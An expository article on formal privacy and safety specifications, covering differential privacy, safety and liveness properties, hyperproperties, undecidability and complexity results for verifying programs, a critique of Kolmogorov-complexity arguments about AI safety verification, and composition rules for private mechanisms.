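# Formal definitions of privacy and safety, and the difficulty of verifying them in large systems

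## What a formal definition says and what checking it involves

A formal definition of privacy or safety, which computer scientists call a specification, is an exact mathematical statement of what a computer system must or must not do. Verification means establishing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A short specification can cover a vast number of cases. Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy in data analysis, is a single inequality, but for a dataset of 30 people who have each answered one yes/no question, it has to hold for about 16 billion pairs of datasets. The specification "This program never sends that packet" covers every possible run of the program, including runs that never end.

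### Differential privacy

The definition of differential privacy dates to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which considers a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers questions about them. The server adds random noise to the true answer before releasing it. The definition specifies how well the noise must hide any one person.

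A mechanism is a randomised program that takes a dataset and releases an output. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in the data of one protected unit, usually one person. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Swapping one dataset for its neighbour multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε, plus a small slack δ. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable.

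S can be read as the set of outputs that would lead to some harm for a particular person, such as every published table that would make an insurer raise her premium. Let D be the dataset with her record and D′ the dataset without it. Taking part then multiplies the probability of that harm by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. The inequality does not refer to what the insurer already knows. In *Programming Language Techniques for Differential Privacy*, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues count it among the definition's attractions that nobody has to guess what information attackers hold, what they are looking for, or whether they are working together.

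The parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε and δ are both 0, the two probabilities must be equal. At ε = 0.1 they may differ by up to about 10 per cent, at ε = 1 by a factor of about 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000, which constrains them very little.

The slack δ allows for rare failures, and even a small value can permit a severe one. Dwork (2022) describes in *Differential privacy* a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. She advises choosing δ as small as the failure probabilities that cryptographers tolerate. Checking is simpler when δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy. It is enough to compare the probabilities of single outputs, as Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser (2020) do in *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs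 as Differentially Private*, because adding up the inequalities for single outputs gives the inequality for any set of them.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness. The definition involves no assumption about how the data arose, so the mechanism must satisfy it even for pairs of neighbouring datasets that nobody would ever collect.

"Neighbouring" can also be defined in different ways. Some authors let neighbours differ by replacing one person's record, others by adding or removing it. Dwork notes that this choice rarely changes the privacy loss by more than a factor of two. The choice of protected unit matters much more. A film recommendation service could protect each single rating or each customer's whole history of ratings. Protecting single ratings is weaker, since it may hide that a customer watched a particular western but still reveal that she watches mostly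 westerns.

### A worked case: randomised response

Randomised response, which predates the definition, is a survey technique for asking embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

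If the whole dataset is one respondent's true answer, the two possible datasets, "yes" and "no", are neighbours. The mechanism outputs "yes" with probability 3/4 if the truth is yes and 1/4 if the truth is no, a ratio of 3. The output "no" gives the same ratio with the two cases reversed. These are the only outputs, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.10, with δ = 0. More generally, a respondent who tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) gets ε-differential privacy. For ε = 0.1, that probability is 52.5 per cent, only slightly above chance.

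The ratio of 3 also limits what an onlooker can learn. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a respondent's true answer is yes should raise that estimate to 25 per cent after hearing "yes". The survey can still estimate the true share of yes answers, because the noise averages out over many people. If a fraction p of the respondents would truthfully say yes, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. A survey in which 40 per cent say yes therefore suggests a true share of about 30 per cent.

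### Requirements on a single run

Differential privacy constrains probabilities, but many other specifications concern what happens in a run, meaning one execution of a program. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from one atomic step from the previous state. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in that set.

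*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "never send this packet" is a safety property, and "every request eventually gets a response" is a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact by looking at finite stretches of a run. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it is already beyond repair: no continuation gives an acceptable run. Once the packet has left the machine, nothing the program does later can unsend it. With a liveness property, every finite stretch still has some acceptable continuation. A server that has ignored a request for a year may answer it in the next second. (Few customers would be satisfied with that, and a deadline changes the class: "answer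 within one second" is a safety property, since there is an identifiable moment at which the second runs out.)

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right result" combines "it never finishes with a wrong result" and "it finishes". The two parts need different proofs. For liveness, the prover typically finds a quantity that shrinks as the program proceeds and cannot shrink forever. For safety, the prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

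Lamport illustrates invariants with a producer process that puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and a consumer process that takes them out. The bad events are adding to a full buffer and taking from an empty one. The two processes may interleave in any order, which produces far too many sequences to test. The invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. It holds at the start, when n = 0. The producer adds a message only after checking that there is room, and the consumer takes one only after checking that the buffer is not empty. The other process may act between the check and the action that follows it. But the consumer can only lower n, so it cannot use up the room the producer has found, and the producer can only raise n, so it cannot empty the buffer before the consumer takes a message. These few checks on single steps cover every run, whatever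 its length.

### Requirements that compare runs

The requirement "the output does not depend on the secret" needs different treatment, because no single run can violate it. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints 1. Whether the 1 reveals anything about the bit depends on what the program would have printed if the bit had been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name "hyperproperty" for requirements on a program's whole set of runs. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, where each member is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system.

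Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes one version of the secrecy requirement, observational determinism, as a formula over pairs of runs:

∀π ∀π′: (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′).

Here π and π′ stand for any two runs of the system, l for the public input, o for the visible output, and G for "at every moment". Any two runs with the same public input must show the same output throughout, whatever the secrets were. Robustness, the engineering requirement that a small disturbance should not greatly change a system's behavior, is also a hyperproperty because it compares a disturbed run with an undisturbed one.

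Two finite partial runs are enough to show that a system violates observational determinism, so Clarkson and Schneider class the property as 2-safety. They proved that a checker can treat any 2-safety property as an ordinary safety property of a larger system, made of two copies of the original running in parallel. If the original has a million states, the larger system can have up to a trillion.

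The English sentence about the secret can be formalized in more than one way. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit h, choosing among the three arbitrarily. The program passes if the requirement is that the set of possible outputs be the same for every secret, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever h is. It fails observational determinism, because two runs with the same public input can print different bits. A revised version that always outputs h fails the first requirement too, even though each of its runs was already possible in the original. Removing runs from a program can therefore break this secrecy requirement, although it can never break a safety property.

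Adding probabilities to the same program lets us measure how much it leaks, instead of only checking whether its possible outputs meet a yes-or-no requirement. Suppose it picks each option with probability 1/3. It then prints 1 with probability 2/3 if h = 1 and with probability 1/3 if h = 0. The ratio is 2, so if the two values of h count as neighbours, the program is differentially private with ε = ln 2, about 0.69.

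Differential privacy is therefore a hyperproperty that compares one program's behaviour on two inputs. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014) call it a probabilistic 2-safety property in *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic*, and the logic presented in *HyperPCTL* (2018) can express both it and secrecy requirements. Differential privacy compares two distributions over outputs. One observed run on each input cannot confirm or rule out any value of ε, because either output might have been rare.

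### Counting the cases

Thirty yes/no records can form 2^30 different datasets, a little over a billion. Under the replace-one rule, each dataset has 30 neighbours, one for each record that could flip. Multiplying 2^30 by 30 counts every pair twice, so there are 30 × 2^29, or 16,106,127,360, neighbouring pairs. For 100 records, there are about 6 × 10^31.

For each pair, a checker has to compare two whole distributions. If the mechanism applies randomised response to every record, its output is a string of 30 answers, and each distribution covers 2^30 possible strings. Checking every string for every pair takes about 1.7 × 10^19 comparisons, or some 550 years at a billion a second. The checker also has to compute the probabilities it compares. Gaboardi and colleagues model a program as a circuit with m random input bits, where the probability of an output is the share of the 2^m settings of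 those bits that produce it. A brute-force checker has to try all 2^m settings for each dataset.

This mechanism can be checked with a few lines of algebra. The probability of any given string of answers is a product of 30 factors, one per person, each equal to 3/4 or 1/4. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so 29 of the factors are the same for both and cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving 3 or 1/3. The same argument works for 300 million people. But it depends on knowing that the mechanism handles each record separately with fresh coins. A large program that joins tables, loops until some condition holds and reuses intermediate results does not have this simple form.

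### Three separate questions

Anyone who relies on a formal definition has to ask whether the definition captures what people want, whether a given system meets it, and whether an outsider can confirm that it does. These questions are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others.

Mathematics cannot fully settle whether a definition captures what people want. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions of safety and liveness were correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. Instead, they supported the definitions with examples and with the fact that safety properties correspond to closed sets in topology and liveness properties to dense sets. Definitions of information-flow policies are less settled, and Clarkson and Schneider remark that none has universal acceptance.

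In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the most natural definition of privacy, that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that a formal version of this goal is impossible, and a variant of the result shows that a database can compromise the privacy of people whose records are not in it. For example, a study that finds that smoking causes cancer changes what an insurer believes about every smoker, including those who never took part. Differential privacy instead bounds only the added risk from taking part. A smoker whose premium rises because of the study may feel that her privacy was breached, but under this definition it was not, since the study would have reached the same finding without her.

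Whether a system meets the definition is a mathematical question with a definite answer, but people get the answer wrong. Gaboardi and colleagues observe that researchers mostly analyse private algorithms on paper, that the proofs are often intricate, and that several wrong versions of the sparse vector technique, a well-known algorithm, appeared in the literature. Even when a proof about an algorithm is correct, the code that runs may not implement the algorithm faithfully.

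An outsider faces a different difficulty. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who sees each state of a system as it appears but cannot look inside. At any moment she has seen only a finite part of the run, so she should declare that a property holds only if every possible continuation would satisfy it. She can detect a violation of "never send this packet" but cannot confirm compliance, because the packet could always be sent next. For "always answer", she can neither detect a violation nor confirm compliance. For hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider also let the observer reset the system and rerun it as often as she likes, which gives her a finite collection of unfinished runs.

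Randomised response has the same weakness. A survey app could flip fair coins for its first ten thousand respondents and record everyone's true answers after that. Anyone who can read the code and knows the app is running it would find the switch, but an auditor who tested the app on nine thousand known answers would see about three quarters of them reported correctly, which is the rate expected from fair coins.

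### Sound and complete checkers

People who have the code usually want a program to do the checking. A checker takes a system and a specification and either approves or rejects the system. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that complies. Neither property is enough by itself, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. When a wrong approval would mean leaked records or a crashed machine, designers generally insist on soundness and accept that the checker will reject some compliant systems.

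Fuzz, a programming language for private data analysis, has a type checker that tracks sensitivity (how far one person's data can move a result) through each part of a program. It accepts the program as private only if the noise is large enough for that sensitivity. Every program it accepts is ε-differentially private, a theorem that Barthe and colleagues set out in their survey of programming-language techniques. But the checker is incomplete. It rejects some programs that are private, so a rejection is not evidence of a leak. For example, many private algorithms take as an input the number of times to repeat a step. Fuzz then cannot fix a sensitivity in advance, so it falls back on the useless bound of infinity and rejects the program.

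Better engineering can make a sound checker reject fewer good programs, but it cannot eliminate these rejections for arbitrary programs because, as Gaboardi and colleagues note, whether a program is differentially private is in general undecidable.

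## Why checking arbitrary programs is undecidable or intractable

A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right yes-or-no answer to every instance of it in finite time. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. Suppose a program D always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs D to find out whether that program halts on its own code. G loops forever if D's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "never halts". When G receives its own code, D's answer is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

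### From halting to safety

No checker can decide for every program whether it satisfies the safety property "never send this packet", because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w without any visible action, then sends the forbidden packet if the simulation stops. The new program satisfies the property exactly when M runs forever on w, so checking it would decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

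Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues and adds a concrete example. A program of a few lines checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so Pérez-Acle found none when running the program for a million steps.

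Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost every rule about behaviour. No checker can decide, for every program, a property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input and that some programs have and others lack. The proof again uses the halting problem. Let q be a program that has the property if a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks it, and lacks the property otherwise. A new program can simulate M on w without producing output and then, if the simulation stops, behave like q. Whether this new program has the property depends on whether M halts on w, so a checker for the property would also solve the halting problem.

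The theorem does not cover properties of the program text, such as having at most 100 states, which a checker can read directly. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes this distinction and classifies alignment as undecidable because safety concerns what a system does, not how its code looks. That is correct for a checker that must handle every program, but it does not rule out a proof about one particular system.

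### Which answers a checker can confirm

Even when no checker can decide whether programs obey a rule, a checker may be able to confirm one of the two answers, meaning that it eventually recognises every program for which that answer is right, and no others. An outside observer can detect a violation of "never send this packet" but cannot confirm compliance. Pérez-Acle proves that the same asymmetry holds for a checker that can read the code and has no time limit. A procedure that confirmed exactly the compliant programs would also confirm that M never halts. Running that procedure alongside M would then solve the halting problem.

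For confidentiality, no algorithm can confirm in general either that a program complies or that it leaks. Suppose a program holding a secret bit must publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. One program simulates M and publishes the secret if M halts, so it complies exactly when M runs forever. Another program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it first simulates M and publishes 0 only if M halts. This program leaks exactly when M runs forever, because then one run publishes a 0 and the other publishes nothing. Confirming that the first program complies or that the second leaks therefore requires confirming that M runs forever, which no algorithm can do for every M.

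Two finite partial runs can expose a violation of observational determinism because it requires the outputs to agree at every moment, which makes a late output a violation. Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing, so a late output is not yet a violation because the slow run may still catch up.

No algorithm can confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation for responsiveness either, the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. This is because no algorithm can confirm non-halting for every machine M that never halts. Suppose a program handles request number n by simulating M for n steps, then answers if M is still running and loops forever if M has halted. This program complies exactly when M never halts. A program that answers requests only after M has halted violates the rule exactly when M never halts.

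The limit remains even if programmers must attach proofs. Any fixed system of mechanically checkable certificates can cover only a confirmable class of programs, since a checker can try one candidate certificate after another. A sound system must therefore leave out some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound system cannot certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the certificate checker's code. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, adding fewer than a thousand characters each time.

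### Time limits and finite machines

Real programs run on finite machines and often under a time limit. With a limit of T steps, each of these rules becomes decidable, as long as "answer every request" covers a fixed number of requests. The checker runs the program for T steps and looks at the result.

Reading a program's code is not always quicker than running it. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must spend roughly T steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. If the checker finished well within the limit, the program would have enough time left to make the verdict wrong. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole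 run was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

Finite memory makes safety decidable even without a time limit, but the check can take too long to be practical. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so a program that has run for 2^m steps must have repeated a state and will do nothing new afterwards. For 100 bits, less than 13 bytes, that is about 10^30 steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

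These are worst cases, but Pérez-Acle also examined 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent. Running them for 16 steps cut this to 2.9 per cent, and 32 steps to 0.2 per cent. At 128 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs in the sample.

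Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove every error. At every limit from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at 1,024 and 4,096 steps. Every one came from a program that published the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two values of the secret, so one run was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

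Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". The simulations are weak evidence about typical software, because random strings of two dozen instructions hardly resemble it and the error counts leave out programs whose true status Pérez-Acle could not determine. It is also easy to delay a violation deliberately, as in the survey app, which needs only a counter to stop flipping coins after ten thousand respondents.

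### Privacy with one bit in and one bit out

Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* that checking differential privacy is undecidable even for programs with one yes/no input and one yes/no output. Such a program has only one pair of neighbouring datasets, and pure differential privacy comes down to four inequalities. They translate any two-counter machine, a very simple computer that can simulate any program, into a mechanism that finishes with probability 1 and is ε-differentially private exactly when the machine never halts.

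A short mechanism shows how this is possible. It holds one secret bit and simulates M one step at a time, flipping a fair coin after each step. If the coin lands heads, the mechanism prints 0 and stops. If M halts first, the mechanism prints the secret bit. When M never halts, the output is always 0, which is perfectly private. When M halts after 100 steps, the mechanism prints 1 with probability about 10⁻³⁰ if the secret is 1, and never if the secret is 0. The ratio of these two probabilities is infinite, so no finite ε bounds it.

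If a mechanism finishes with probability 1, someone with the code can still confirm a violation by working through longer and longer sequences of coin flips, which narrows down each output probability as far as she likes. If one probability is more than e^ε times the other, she will eventually find out, but if the mechanism complies, she may never be certain of it. *SuperDP* (2026) is a recent example of work on refuting privacy claims automatically. Allowing a positive δ helps with the short mechanism. The chance that it is still running after 40 coin flips is below 10⁻¹², so if M has not halted by then, the mechanism is differentially private with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻¹².

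### Program classes for which privacy is decidable

Barthe and colleagues also describe a class of programs, DiPWhile, for which an algorithm can always decide whether a program is differentially private. Inputs and outputs must come from finite sets. A program may draw random real numbers and integers to use as noise, but not inside a while loop. These numbers can affect the output only through comparisons, such as whether a noisy answer is above a threshold.

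Because of the restrictions, the checker does not need to track the value of any random number. It records only which distribution each number came from and which comparisons have been true so far, and these have finitely many combinations. From them it computes the probability of each output as a formula in ε, then determines whether the definition's inequalities hold for every positive ε. Whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers and exponentials is a long-standing open problem, but McCallum and Weispfenning found a decision procedure for a fragment that includes these inequalities.

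The accompanying tool, DiPC, handles programs whose loops have a fixed number of rounds. Barthe and colleagues tested it on the sparse vector technique, which compares a series of noisy query answers with a noisy threshold and reports which ones exceed it. Proving privacy for three queries, each with only three possible answers, took about 14 minutes. For one of the incorrect versions of the algorithm, DiPC found a violation with two queries in about two seconds, while an earlier testing tool needed ten queries. But a proof for three queries does not establish privacy for four. DiPWhile also lacks Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) addresses.

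*On Linear Time Decidability of Differential Privacy for Programs with Unbounded Inputs* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2021) removes the limit on the number of queries. It models mechanisms such as the sparse vector technique as automata with finitely many control states, which can read any number of real-valued query answers but store only one real number at a time.

They also relax the question. Their algorithm decides whether there is some constant d for which the mechanism is dε-differentially private for every positive ε, rather than checking a given privacy level. The answer depends only on whether the graph of the automaton's states contains certain kinds of cycles and paths, so the algorithm runs in time proportional to the automaton's size. If the mechanism is private, the algorithm also computes a suitable d. A data owner who finds d too large can run the mechanism with a smaller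 ε.

### Programs without loops

Undecidability requires programs that can run for an unlimited time. A program without loops always finishes, and a checker can in principle go through every case. Gaboardi and colleagues proved that deciding ε-differential privacy for such programs is nevertheless complete for the complexity class coNP^#P.

The "coNP" part covers claims that a single counterexample can refute, such as "no setting of these variables makes this formula true". Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but finding one may require searching through exponentially many settings. The "#P" part covers counting problems, such as "how many settings make this formula true?". A single counterexample can also refute a claim in coNP^#P, but even checking a proposed counterexample can require counting.

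Privacy has this structure because a counterexample consists of two neighbouring datasets and an output that is more than e^ε times as likely on one as on the other. To find each probability, the checker has to count the settings of the random bits that produce the output. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so it is as hard as any of them. Researchers generally believe that such problems take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it.

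To show that the problem is this hard, Gaboardi and colleagues start from one that was already known to be complete for the class. Let φ(x, y) be a logical formula over two groups of true/false variables, x and y. Is it true that, for every setting of x, at most half of the settings of y make φ true? They turn φ into a mechanism that protects a single secret bit z:

1. Choose x, y and one further bit p uniformly at random.
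2. If p = 0 and φ(x, y) is false, flip z. Otherwise leave z unchanged.
3. Output x together with the resulting bit.

This is randomised response, except that the probability of a false answer depends on x. If a share f of the settings of y make φ true for a given x, the mechanism flips z with probability (1 − f)/2. When f is at most 1/2, that probability is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the mechanism is at most (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 times as likely to output the true bit as the false one, just as in the survey with two coin flips. If f is above 1/2 for any setting of x, the flipping probability for that setting is below 1/4 and the ratio is above 3. The mechanism is therefore ln 3-differentially private exactly when, for every setting of x, at most half of the settings of y make φ true.

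For example, let φ be "x₁ and (y₁ or y₂)". If x₁ is false, φ is always false, so the mechanism flips z half the time and its output reveals nothing about z. If x₁ is true, three of the four settings of y make φ true. The mechanism then flips z with probability 1/8, so an output can be 7 times as likely under one value of z as under the other. The mechanism is therefore not ln 3-differentially private, and the smallest ε it satisfies is ln 7, about 1.95.

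The counting is easy with two y-variables, but with 100 x-variables and 100 y-variables, a checker may have to search 2^100 settings of x for a bad one, and count over 2^100 settings of y for each. A single bad setting breaks the guarantee, even though the mechanism outputs it only about once in 10^30 runs.

Even a rough estimate of ε can be hard to compute. Gaboardi and colleagues consider a mechanism that takes a bit y and a list of bits x. It applies strong randomised response (say, ε = 0.1) to y and weak randomised response (say, ε = 10) to the value of a formula φ(x). If φ has the same value for every x, the second answer reveals nothing and the mechanism has ε = 0.1. If φ takes both values, changing a single bit of some x changes φ(x), and the mechanism has ε = 10. Distinguishing the two cases requires determining whether φ is constant, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient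 algorithm can estimate ε to within any fixed error for every loop-free program. However, if the program is a combination of mechanisms with known privacy parameters, an efficient algorithm can approximate the total privacy loss.

### Adding loops

The problem can still be decidable for programs with loops if their memory is fixed. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2023) studies programs with loops, coin flips and a fixed set of true/false variables. These programs have finitely many states, though the number can be exponential in the length of the code. Deciding whether such a program is differentially private is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which contains coNP^#P, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time.

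The hardness proof adds one secret bit b to the input of any program C of this kind. If b = 1, the new program runs C and then returns 1. If b = 0, it returns 1 immediately. If C finishes with probability 1 on every input, the new program always returns 1 and is perfectly private. If C has some chance of running forever on some input, the new program can fail to halt when b = 1 but not when b = 0, so it isn't private for any ε. Checking privacy is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether C finishes with probability 1, which is PSPACE-hard.

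This argument treats "never halts" as an output that an attacker can see, although no observer could confirm it in finite time. Barthe and colleagues' undecidability proof avoids this problem because its mechanisms halt with probability 1. Bun and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell a perfectly private program from one that violates (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

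### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that AI safety verification faces a further limit based on information. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and a policy, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy".

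For any sound formal theory, there is a threshold such that the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" when n is above it. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then output x. The program needs to contain only the theory, the search procedure and the number n, so its length grows roughly with log n. For large n, it would be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a string that no program of n bits or fewer can output.

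Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity, but this does not follow, because the proof never uses P. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory cannot prove K(x) > n for large n, and adding "and P(x)" to an unprovable statement leaves it unprovable. A verifier has to establish only P(x); it does not have to establish how complex x is. Suppose the policy is that a car's planned speed must not exceed 30 kilometres per hour. A checker that reads the speed from the output can certify every compliant interaction, however complex the input camera images are. The same is true of any policy that a program can evaluate on a given input and output.

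Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. But a program that checks such proofs is a fixed verifier, so if every compliant output can come with a valid proof, the limit Hasan claims for fixed verifiers does not exist. The halting problem and Rice's theorem already give the negative result for policies that no program can evaluate. Pérez-Acle's self-searching program comes closer to what Hasan wanted, because it is safe and about the same size as the certificate checker, yet the checker cannot certify it.

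### Which programs escape these results

All of these theorems concern checkers that must answer correctly for every program in some broad class. Someone deciding which programs may run usually needs less. In Pérez-Acle's formulation, that person needs a checkable list that includes every program they must admit and none they must refuse, but it may omit any number of other safe programs. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe.

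A crude rule for admitting programs can reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "admit a program only if it contains no forbidden operation at all" on every possible machine with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five.

Replacing a rule with one that is easier to check can also help. "Never act without authorisation" is hard to certify because a violation might always come later, whereas "publish a signed attestation on start-up" can be confirmed once the program has done it, because no later action can undo it. The new rule is useful only if it still captures what people wanted from the original.

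The most common way around these results is to write programs so that they are easy to check. The hardness proofs rely on programs that encode a halting question or a large counting problem, which ordinary tasks such as publishing a table of averages don't require. In proof-carrying code, the programmer supplies a proof with the program, and the recipient only has to check it. Finding a proof for an arbitrary program may be impossible, but a programmer who adds noise at a known point, calibrated to the query's sensitivity, already knows why the result is private.

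## Proving privacy by building programs from proved parts

Differential privacy has rules for combining private mechanisms, so a programmer can prove a large program private without comparing the whole program's behaviour on billions of pairs of datasets. The programmer starts with small mechanisms that have short proofs, connects them in ways that preserve the guarantee, and keeps a running total of the privacy loss.

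### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The sensitivity of a numerical query f is the most that its exact answer can change between neighbouring datasets:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbouring D and D′.

The query "How many patients are over 40?" has sensitivity 1, because one person's record can change the count by at most 1. The sum of everyone's income has no finite sensitivity unless the program caps each income. With a cap of $200,000, the sensitivity is 200,000.

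The Laplace mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues introduced along with the definition in 2006, releases f(D) plus random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at x is e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), where the scale b controls how widely the noise spreads. Setting b = Δ/ε makes the mechanism ε-differentially private.

The proof compares the density of an output x on two neighbouring datasets. The factors 1/(2b) cancel, and the ratio is

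e^((|x − f(D′)| − |x − f(D)|)/b).

By the triangle inequality, the two distances in the exponent differ by at most |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. This holds for every x, so integrating the densities over any set of outputs gives the inequality in the definition, with δ = 0. The proof assumes nothing about the data beyond the sensitivity bound.

For the count of patients over 40 with ε = 0.5, the noise scale b is 1/0.5 = 2. The survey of programming-language techniques by Barthe and colleagues also gives an accuracy bound: the error reaches b · ln(1/α) with probability at most α. For α = 0.05, the released count is within about 6 of the true count 95 per cent of the time. An error of that size makes the count useless for a ward of 10 patients but hardly matters for a hospital with 50,000.

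### Post-processing and composition

The post-processing rule allows any further calculation on a private output, with no extra privacy loss, as long as the calculation never uses the original data again. For example, a hospital can round the noisy count or replace a negative count with zero. To see why the rule holds, let g be the calculation and T a set of final results. The final result lies in T exactly when the mechanism's output lies in the set of values that g maps into T, and the privacy definition already bounds the probability of that set.

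When several mechanisms run on the same data, basic composition adds up their ε values and their δ values. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.0. In the pure case, where δ = 0, the probability of a particular list of ten answers is a product of ten factors. Moving to a neighbouring dataset multiplies each factor by at most e^0.1, so it multiplies the product by at most e^1. The rule still holds if an analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

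Queries about separate groups of people have a lower total ε than queries about the same people. If a hospital publishes one noisy count for each age band, adding or removing a patient affects only one of the counts, so the total ε is that of a single count. Researchers call this parallel composition.

For a large number of queries on the same people, advanced composition gives a better bound than simple addition. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, state it for k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private. Together they satisfy (ε_g, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy, where δ′ is any positive number and

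ε_g = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

When ε is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of k. A thousand queries at ε = 0.01 add up to 10 under basic composition, but with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives about 1.76. The total is lower because one noisy answer may make D look more likely than D′ and the next may do the opposite, so their effects partly cancel. The δ′ term covers the rare runs in which too many answers point the same way. For ten queries at ε = 0.1 and the same δ′, the formula gives 1.77, worse than the 1.0 from basic composition. At these values of ε and δ′, the formula gives a lower total than basic composition from 35 queries onward.

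Advanced composition gives only an upper bound. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the exact optimum for mechanisms that all have the same parameters. Murtagh and Vadhan report that this optimum lowers the total ε by 30 to 40 per cent compared with the formula above, and they extended the result to mechanisms with different parameters.

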